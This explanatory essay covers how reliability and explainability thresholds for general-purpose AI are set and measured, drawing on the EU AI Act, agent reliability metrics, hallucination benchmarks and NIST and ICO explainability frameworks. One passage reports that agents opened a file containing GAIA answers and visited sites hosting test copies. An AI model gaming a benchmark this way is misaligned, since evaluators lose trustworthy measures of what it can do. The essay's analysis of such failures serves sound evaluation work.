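# Who sets acceptable levels of explainability and reliability for general-purpose AI

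## What a threshold is and why general-purpose AI makes one hard to set

General-purpose AI is any AI model, or system built on one, that can do a wide range of tasks nobody fixed in advance. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before people rely on such a system, someone has to decide how reliable and explainable it must be. Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job across repeated runs and varied conditions, with failures that are foreseeable and do limited harm. Stability, which is part of reliability, is how consistently the system behaves when a user repeats or rewords a task, or when the maker updates the model. Explainability is how far a person can get a true and usable account of why the system produced an output. An acceptability threshold is the minimum level of a measured property that a system must reach before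 anyone may release it or use it for a given purpose.

In a single week, one model might draft an email for an office worker, answer a patient who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and, connected to a retailer's payment system, read complaints and issue refunds with no employee watching. Such a range of uses is ordinary. In their study of policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) observe that the model that drafts an email can also triage a safeguarding referral (a report that a child or vulnerable adult may be at risk), and that each new use requires only a new prompt.

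"Reliable enough" means something different in each case. The office worker reads the draft before she sends it, so a mistaken sentence takes her half a minute to fix, and a model that needs correcting one time in five may still be useful. The patient usually cannot check the answer. She needs dangerous advice to be rare, and an average over all the model's answers can hide how often it occurs. Each mistake over a refund is small, but nobody catches it. At 10,000 complaints a month, an error rate of 1 per cent means 100 wrong decisions, and a customer who finds a wording that always triggers a payment can use it again. The retailer will also want customers with the same complaint to get the same answer, and a reason to give any customer it turns down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence published in February, found that systems which excelled at complex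 tasks could still make basic errors of fact and logic, and that people still had to verify the outputs in medicine and finance.

### Property, measure, threshold and decision

People discussing acceptable reliability often confuse four things: the property, the measure, the threshold and the decision. In the refund case, the property is reliability. The measure is a procedure that yields a number, such as the share of 2,000 old complaints that the system resolves the same way experienced staff did. The threshold is a value on that measure, perhaps 99 per cent. The decision is what the retailer does once it knows whether the system reaches 99 per cent. It might launch the system, cap refunds at €50, send doubtful cases to an employee, or drop the project.

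Two managers can agree on the 99 per cent threshold and still disagree because one of them thinks the old complaints were too easy. They disagree about the measure, so raising the threshold to 99.5 per cent would not settle the matter.

Risk managers in other industries already keep these steps apart. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the standard process, in which an organisation estimates a risk, compares the estimate with a level it fixed beforehand and, if the estimate is too high, adds safety measures and starts again. An organisation that exceeds the level may have to run deeper tests, notify its board of directors or get a regulator's permission, but it does not necessarily face a ban. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives developers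 separate guidance on setting risk tolerances, measuring risks and making the "go/no-go" choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a threshold as the whole decision rule, including the consequence. The narrower sense, in which a threshold is only the level, is more useful here because two organisations can adopt the same number and attach different consequences to it.

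Koessler and colleagues favour setting the acceptable level of risk before making an estimate, because companies that have already seen an estimate have strong incentives to find it acceptable. They concede that a level fixed in advance gives companies a reason to produce a low estimate instead.

A measure can also be poor even when the score is good. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI agents, proposes minimum values of 0.70 and 0.80 for a reliability coefficient, α, but warns that evaluators may come to treat them as boxes to tick. A score that reaches the minimum is fit to interpret, but it may still not measure the property people cared about. If the retailer's staff used to refuse legitimate claims from customers who wrote poor English, a system that matches their decisions 99 per cent of the time has learned to do the same.

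A numerical threshold is one kind of acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list others, such as requiring that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable, that the operator use the best available technology, or that the people exposed have consented. A regulator can apply criteria like these when nobody has a trustworthy number, as is often the case with explainability.

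### Thresholds of scope

The best-known number in European AI law determines which providers have extra duties, not whether a model is acceptable for a given use. Under *Article 51* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider's extra duties include evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The number of operations doesn't establish whether a model is fit to advise on medicines, for example, since a model just below the threshold may do it badly and one trained with twice as many operations may do it well.

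Other fields also use scope thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues collect several. American law singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets for heightened scrutiny, and the EU's Digital Services Act does the same for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. People don't mistake the bank threshold for a standard of financial soundness, but it is easier to mistake a threshold for AI training computation for a standard of quality, because computation loosely tracks capability, which is easily confused with quality.

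Legislators have practical reasons to count operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, whereas test results require a model to test and effects on the public appear only after release. Fairly authoritative counting methods also exist. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computation only as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, never as a ground for allowing a release. It is crude even as a filter. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that it can miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation and catch a harmless climate model. The threshold also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and that the European Commission, which can amend the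 figure, had not committed to doing so. A new figure would change how many companies have the extra duties, but it would not settle how reliable their models have to be.

The capability thresholds that several AI companies use are also thresholds of acceptability. For instance, a company may decide not to release a model that can give real help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Unlike reliability thresholds, which set a minimum, capability thresholds set a maximum on what a model can do.

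### Why narrow AI allows a fixed test

Narrow AI, also called task-specific AI, does one job, such as matching two photographs of a face or estimating the chance that an offender will reoffend. Its developers define the task, collect examples with known answers, and train the model on most of them. They then test it on the rest and count the mistakes. Relins and Birks stress that this work is part of building the tool, whether or not the developers think of it as safety work. The test produces an error rate, which evaluators can break down by ethnicity, sex or age. Somebody can then judge whether that rate is acceptable given the consequences of a mistake. Wang and colleagues name three merits of such a test: it has an obvious target, it covers the inputs the system will receive in use, and another evaluator can repeat it and get the same result.

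None of this made narrow AI safe, and Relins and Birks acknowledge its poor record in criminal justice. But people who disagreed about those systems could debate a specific number.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines accuracy using a query x, an answer a that may vary from run to run, and a rule, Accept(x, a), that equals 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The system's acceptability rate on x is the probability that Accept(x, a) = 1. Its accuracy is the average of that rate over queries drawn from a distribution μ, which represents a particular mix of questions. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions and the rule as well as the model, and a general-purpose model comes with neither a set mix nor a set rule.

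A general-purpose model's accuracy depends on the mix of queries it receives. In an invented example, a model's answers are acceptable 99 per cent of the time on emails and 90 per cent of the time on medicines. In an office where nine queries in ten are about emails and the rest about medicines, its accuracy is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 90 = 98.1 per cent. On a health website with the proportions reversed, it is 90.9 per cent. The same model would meet a 95 per cent threshold in the office but not on the website. Developers test general-purpose models on standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues note that benchmark tasks often differ greatly from the tasks people use the models for. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) also change a model's behaviour.

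The rule for what counts as success is harder to set. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A summary of a witness statement can be right in many different wordings, and it can mislead without saying anything false if it leaves out an important detail. Relins and Birks conclude that there is no agreed standard of success for most of what people now ask general-purpose AI to do. Even where an automatic check exists, it may not be enough. They cite Rein (2025), who found that code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

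Expert judgement does not reliably fill the gap. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers on mental health. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little in common, was between 0.087 and 0.295. Whether a model met a threshold of "95 per cent safe answers" would then depend heavily on which psychiatrist rated the answers. The paper argues that "safety" needs a sharper definition before anyone can measure it well, and that researchers should work on one rather than abandon the field.

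Updates make a threshold harder to set. Relins and Birks write that approval of one version of a model "says nothing about its successors". That seems slightly too strong, since good results from last month's version are some reason to expect good results from this month's. But earlier results are no substitute for rerunning the test, which an organisation can't do if it never had a proper one.

How much this proves depends on the use. Once the retailer has built its refund system, the task is fixed again. The system either pays or refuses, so staff can label old cases and measure its error rate. Relins and Birks argue that assurance must still cover the underlying model, however narrow the product looks, because the product inherits the model's open-ended language and learned bias. Their argument is persuasive for a summary of a witness statement, where the output is prose. It is weaker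 for a yes-or-no refund, although customers can still type anything into the complaint box. No single test of a general-purpose model can serve every use. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that regulation generally target applications and their consequences.

### Models, systems and the people around them

The refund example depends on the distinction between a model and a system. The model is the trained artefact. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, standing instructions, a connection to a payment account or a filter on the outputs. According to the European Commission, AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems. Two systems built on the same model can differ a good deal in reliability. A €50 cap on refunds limits the harm from a mistake without changing the model.

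The EU's AI Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions (European Commission, *Article 3*). A tester can identify that purpose for a refund system, but has very little to test against for a chatbot that a company sells as help with nearly anything. Legislators had the same difficulty with risk. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, general-purpose AI fitted no single risk category because its risks depend on context, so legislators wrote a separate chapter for the models.

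Several kinds of people and bodies can help set a level. The provider develops a model or system and places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the retailer or a hospital. Legislators write the duties into law, usually in general terms, and regulators enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Standards bodies turn legal duties into technical specifications, but the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) records that by October the Commission had not yet asked them for any on general-purpose models. Outside evaluators test models and systems that they did not build. The affected person bears the consequences, often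 without having chosen the system.

These roles can overlap, and sometimes nobody fills one of them. A retailer that builds its own refund system on a bought-in model is both the system's provider and its deployer. If the patient with the blood-pressure tablets asks a public chatbot at home, there is no deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. That leaves no hospital or pharmacy between her and the provider to decide what counts as good enough for her question.

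None of them has all the relevant knowledge, either. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model but, as Wang and colleagues observe, often cannot foresee the final use. The deployer knows the use but may have no access to the model's internals. Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has the information and capability, or much more of them than others in the chain. On that principle, the retailer would set the acceptable error rate for refunds, and the provider would have to tell the retailer when the underlying model changed.

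## What reliability and stability mean and how they are measured

An error rate shows how often the retailer's refund decisions are wrong, but not whether the same complaint would get the same decision tomorrow, or whether a wrong decision costs €5 or €5,000. Much of the vocabulary of reliability comes from engineers who build flight controls and reactor protection systems, who faced such questions long before language models existed.

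### The engineering definition

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats dependability as the general concept and reliability as one of its attributes, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. *Dependability foundations*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides based on that paper, defines a system as dependable if "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". A failure occurs when the system stops delivering the intended service. Reliability in this tradition is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines reliability more loosely, roughly as consistently producing the intended behaviour and results.

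Calculating the engineers' probability requires defining a failure, the mix of demands on the system and the conditions in which it will run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that all three are unsettled for AI agents. Failure is hard to define because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, for instance by paying a legitimate refund without checking who asked for it. The mix of demands is not fixed, as with other general-purpose systems, and the conditions shift whenever someone changes the surrounding software or data.

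Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose measures that researchers can compute today, as a step towards the classical definition, not a replacement for it. They drew four dimensions from concerns that recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial plant. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks its operating rules and how little harm follows when it does. They leave out availability and maintainability because those depend on the servers, not the agent's behaviour, so the retailer would have to check separately how often the system goes down.

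Stability is part of more than one of these dimensions. Consistency covers whether a system behaves the same way when a user repeats a task, and robustness covers whether it does so when the user rewords the task. None of their measures covers whether behavior stays the same after an update, though they recommend repeating the tests whenever someone changes the model or its instructions.

### How the tests worked

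Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

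Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero for models that supported this setting. Any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding when a server handles many requests at once. The team then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite every instruction five ways to mimic real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a lower-case fragment ending in "pls".

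The team also gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In other runs, the team renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its scores, reports that agents could open a file containing the answers to GAIA, one of the benchmarks, and that many went straight to websites hosting copies of the test. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

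### Consistency and success over repeated runs

The measure closest to everyday talk of consistency is outcome consistency:

C_out = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, Σₜ means "add up over all tasks", and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds (p̂ₜ = 1). It also scores 1 if every run fails (p̂ₜ = 0), because −1 squared is 1. It scores 0 if half its runs succeed.

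Two hypothetical agents would both score 80 per cent on an ordinary benchmark. Agent A always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B succeeds on 80 per cent of runs on every task, and nobody can predict which runs will fail. If B's runs are independent of one another, the agents differ as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
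| At least one success in five runs of a random task | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Ten successes in ten runs | 80% | 11% |

B's consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and its chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. A programmer with a good automatic test can let B try five times and keep an attempt that passes, so B is the better agent for her. The retailer has no such test, and it can't try several refunds on the same customer to find the right one. With A, its staff could learn which kinds of complaint the agent gets wrong and handle those themselves, but B's errors follow no pattern they could find.

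In the real tests, outcome consistency was modest for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.83 on the airline tasks and 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least four in ten GAIA tasks. The airline score implies such mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of tackling a problem.

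High consistency does not by itself show that an agent performs well. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9 per cent, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best, because it nearly always fails. The formula also depends only on whether runs succeed, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers would score 1.

The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that is equally likely to succeed or fail on every run should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes all the same. As Rabanser and colleagues intended, the formula describes the runs that researchers observed. If a deployer reads the score as a forecast, the agent will look somewhat better than it is.

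The team's preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave 0 to any task without a unanimous result. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's account for general readers, therefore reported outcome consistency between 30 and 75 per cent. The tracker now uses the corrected formula, a newer set of models and the repaired GAIA test, and its scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. A company that had copied a minimum of 0.7 from the preprint would have had to reset it.

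Two further measures cover how an agent reaches its result. Trajectory consistency is how similar the agent's actions are across runs, in both their mix and their order. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Resource consistency is how similar the costs are across runs. If the same request uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) on Monday and 50,000 on Tuesday, the retailer can't budget for it, even when both answers are right.

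### Robustness to rewording and faults

Prompt robustness measures what happens when users put the same request in different words:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy on the original instructions, and Acc_para is its accuracy on the paraphrases. The score is Acc_para divided by Acc₀, and "min" caps it at 1 for agents that do better on the paraphrases. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 68 per cent scores 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues use the same ratio for accuracy with injected faults and after changes to data formats.

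Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Reworded prompts caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for prompt robustness on the airline tasks and 0.91 on GAIA. The team suggests that the airline's tools allow only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

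An agent with a perfect score can still treat customers unequally, because the ratio compares averages. Suppose an agent handles half of all complaints correctly only when they are in formal English, and the other half only when they are in casual English. Its accuracy is 50 per cent in both styles, so its prompt robustness is 1. Yet every customer's result depends on how she writes. A retailer that wants the same complaint to get the same answer should also count how many individual decisions change when its staff reword the complaints.

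### Predictability and calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. If a coding agent claims 90 per cent confidence that it has found a bug and is right 55 per cent of the time, a team that lets the agent block changes automatically will lose a lot of good work. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration as

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

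They sort the agent's N results into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. Bin b holds n_b results, c̄_b is the average confidence in that bin, and ȳ_b is the share of its results that were correct. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident on 60 tasks and right on 75 per cent of them, and 60 per cent confident on another 40 tasks and right on 55 per cent. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and their weighted average is 0.11, so the agent scores 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.89 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 0.73.

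Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by saying "80 per cent" after every task, which would never warn anyone about a particular failure. A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, scored 0.52, so a retailer that sent the model's least confident decisions to staff would catch few of its mistakes. On GAIA, discrimination has hardly improved across model generations and has worsened in some of the newest models.

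The team measures predictability as a whole with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). This score is not fully independent of accuracy, although the team presents its measures that way, because an agent can raise it just by getting more tasks right. An agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy on the airline tasks, 79.5 per cent, would score about 0.837 by stating 79.5 per cent confidence every time. GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.844.

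### Safety

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

S_comp, for compliance, is the share of tasks in which the model breaks no rules. For the remaining tasks, S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach in each task, with low severity counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had an S_comp of 0.936 and an S_harm of 0.400. This means it broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its combined score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96.

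The newest models broke rules less often than older ones. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. But their safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a grave breach in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a trivial breach in 4 per cent. The severity weights are also lenient. The team told the GPT-4o judge to class exposed personal data as "high" severity, from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the formula treats anything between 5.5 and 8 as medium. A deployer worried about data leaks would do better to set a limit on leaks directly.

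### Overall scores and the newest models

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it has risen only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy has risen steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The scores below are for three of the newest models they tested and come from the GPT-5.5 pages and Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google.

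| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, airline | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
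| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have scored 0.86 over both benchmarks, just behind the 0.87 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

Whether reliability has improved "only slightly" depends partly on the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall average and was already high in most of the older models, so that third had little room to rise. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which came out less than five months apart, overall reliability on the airline tasks rose from 0.81 to 0.89. That is an increase of only 0.08, but it closes about two-fifths of the gap to a perfect score. The finding that consistency remains low is better supported, because readers can check it against the separate figures.

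The results also stop in May 2026. Princeton HAL says it had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the 15 agents do not include GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Astra models, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The study's findings cover only two years of models, and newer ones may not follow the same pattern.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. On each benchmark they used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. The AI judge they used to assess safety can be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they would be with settings tuned for accuracy. The study also excludes deliberate attacks, so a high robustness score would not mean the retailer is safe from a customer who searches for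 a wording that always triggers a payment.

### Stability across updates

An update can leave accuracy unchanged and still change many decisions. If the old and new versions of a refund system each get 95 per cent of complaints right but fail on different ones, 10 per cent of customers would get a different decision after the update. The simplest measure of this change is the share of tasks whose outcome differs when staff run them on both versions.

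That share means little unless the tester knows how much each version's results vary from run to run. Two runs of Agent B, with no update between them, would disagree on 32 per cent of tasks. A retailer needs to run each version several times to distinguish the effect of the update from ordinary variation.

Newer versions usually score better on average, but not on everything. A comparison with Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the share of airline tasks without a rule breach fell from 0.949 with GPT-5.2 to 0.936 with GPT-5.5, although with 26 tasks this could easily be chance. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a post by Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, reports a clearer decline, with GPT-5.6 doing worse than GPT-5.5 on identical tasks with the same tools, instructions and settings. Toloka tested the models at different times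 and could not see whether OpenAI had changed anything else, so the new model may not be the whole cause. Deployers cannot see this either, and the cause makes little difference to their customers.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because equally accurate models can fail in different ways. One model may fail on a known set of tasks and another at random, and users can safely work around only the known failures. To the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway, they reply that a model that is always right would also be consistent, robust and easy to predict, but current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

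The objection is stronger when accuracy is higher. At 80 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but at 99 per cent it cannot fall below 0.96. Even so, an agent like B with 99 per cent accuracy would fail at least once in five runs on about 5 per cent of tasks, against 1 per cent for an agent like A. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious failures are. Of two agents that fail equally often, one may misname folders while the other deletes them. Separate measurement therefore remains worthwhile wherever a single failure could do serious harm.

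The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ten ideas every time would score well but be useless, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their measures can weight them differently or drop some. That is sensible, but the overall score is then not a neutral fact about a model, because whoever picks the weights partly decides what is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the required level of reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy.

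### How often models guess

The patient asking about ibuprofen needs the model to answer "I don't know" rather than give a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in fields that include health, law, business and software. Most tests give no marks for "I don't know" and deduct none for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the benchmark that this rewards developers whose models attempt every question. AA-Omniscience deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

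The rates differ widely between leading models. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also seems to matter, since the benchmark's page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 per cent on medium effort.

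Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and it is easy to misread. A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false. The rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so the correct answers are left out altogether. It shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 of the other 100. Its rate is 59 per cent, and 5.9 per cent of all its replies are false. A model that answers only 400 correctly and gets 66 of the other 600 wrong has a rate of 11 per cent, but 6.6 per cent of its replies are false. The rate also includes every wrong answer, whether the model made something up or repeated a common error from its training data.

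The best model can therefore have a poor rate. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads the benchmark with 79 per cent of answers correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong, and its rate is roughly 57 per cent. The patient would want to know how often a health answer is false and how often the model declines when it should, but neither the net score nor the rate measures both.

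Other organisations use the name "hallucination rate" for different quantities. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. Within hours OpenAI had changed this to 2 per cent, according to archived copies of the page cited in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). At the same time, it lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance, and it continued to change the metric afterwards. Astra would have met a rule requiring "a hallucination rate below 5 per cent" on either of OpenAI's figures. On Artificial Analysis' measure, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, would exceed that limit by 54 percentage points.

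## What explainability means and how far it can be measured

The rival hallucination rates at least all count errors. The things people call explanations have much less in common. Suppose the retailer's system refuses to refund a customer €40 for a kettle that arrived cracked, and she asks why. She could get five kinds of answer:

- How the model works inside: an engineer describes which parts of the network respond to words about damage, and how they affect the decision.
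- Why this output came out: the customer's spelling tipped the decision, and the system pays if someone corrects it.
- What the model writes about its own reasoning: the photograph did not show the crack clearly.
- How the organisation reached the decision: the retailer lets the system refuse claims under €50 without an employee looking at them.
- What justifies the decision: the retailer's terms exclude damage reported after 30 days, and the customer wrote on day 41.

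In this invented case, the refusal is justified, but bad spelling caused it, and the model's own account includes neither the spelling nor the deadline. A judge deciding whether the retailer owes €40 may need only the terms, but an investigator who suspects that the system treats poor spellers worse needs to know the cause, and the terms would mislead her.

### How NIST and the UK regulator divide the subject

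*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links explainability to how a system made a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user. In a review of experimental psychology, NIST (2021) had argued that these are separate requirements. Explainability in the broad sense covers both. For the patient who asked about ibuprofen, an account of the model's calculations would explain how it arrived at a warning, but learning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure would be more useful to her.

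*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the same institute, breaks the idea down further into four principles. An explainable system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), and its intended audience can understand the explanations (meaningful). The explanations correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy), and the system operates only where it was designed to work and when it is confident enough (knowledge limits). The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system that printed "refused under company policy" after every refusal would satisfy it.

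Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, because a system can pay the right customer and give a false reason. It is also in tension with the meaningful principle, since the customer may not understand a full account of the process, and a summary she can follow leaves things out. Knowledge limits overlap with reliability. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing knowledge limits, though some of this is now covered by measures of how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer.

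The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from the people who receive explanations. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types, shown here as the retailer might apply them.

| Type | What the retailer would tell the customer |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system refused her claim |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review the refusal |
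| Data | What information about her the system used |
| Fairness | How the retailer checks for bias, and whether it treated her like other customers |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is |
| Impact | How the system's decisions may affect her and others |

The ICO also separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governs its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular decision. It expects staff, affected people and auditors to need different levels of detail. The retailer could write most of the table from its own records and test results. The rationale is much harder to write, because the ICO asks which features and parameters mattered most, and a retailer that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the model's parameters.

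### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, describes a property called completeness:

Σᵢ φᵢ ≈ f(x) − f(x′)

Here f(x) is the model's output on the real input, f(x′) is its output on a neutral baseline such as a blank complaint, and φᵢ is the score for part i of the input. The scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the system gives the kettle complaint a 90 per cent chance of a refund and a blank one 30 per cent, the scores should total 60 percentage points. A method might give 45 points to "the kettle arrived cracked", 10 to a sentence about the customer's years of loyalty and 5 to her closing thanks.

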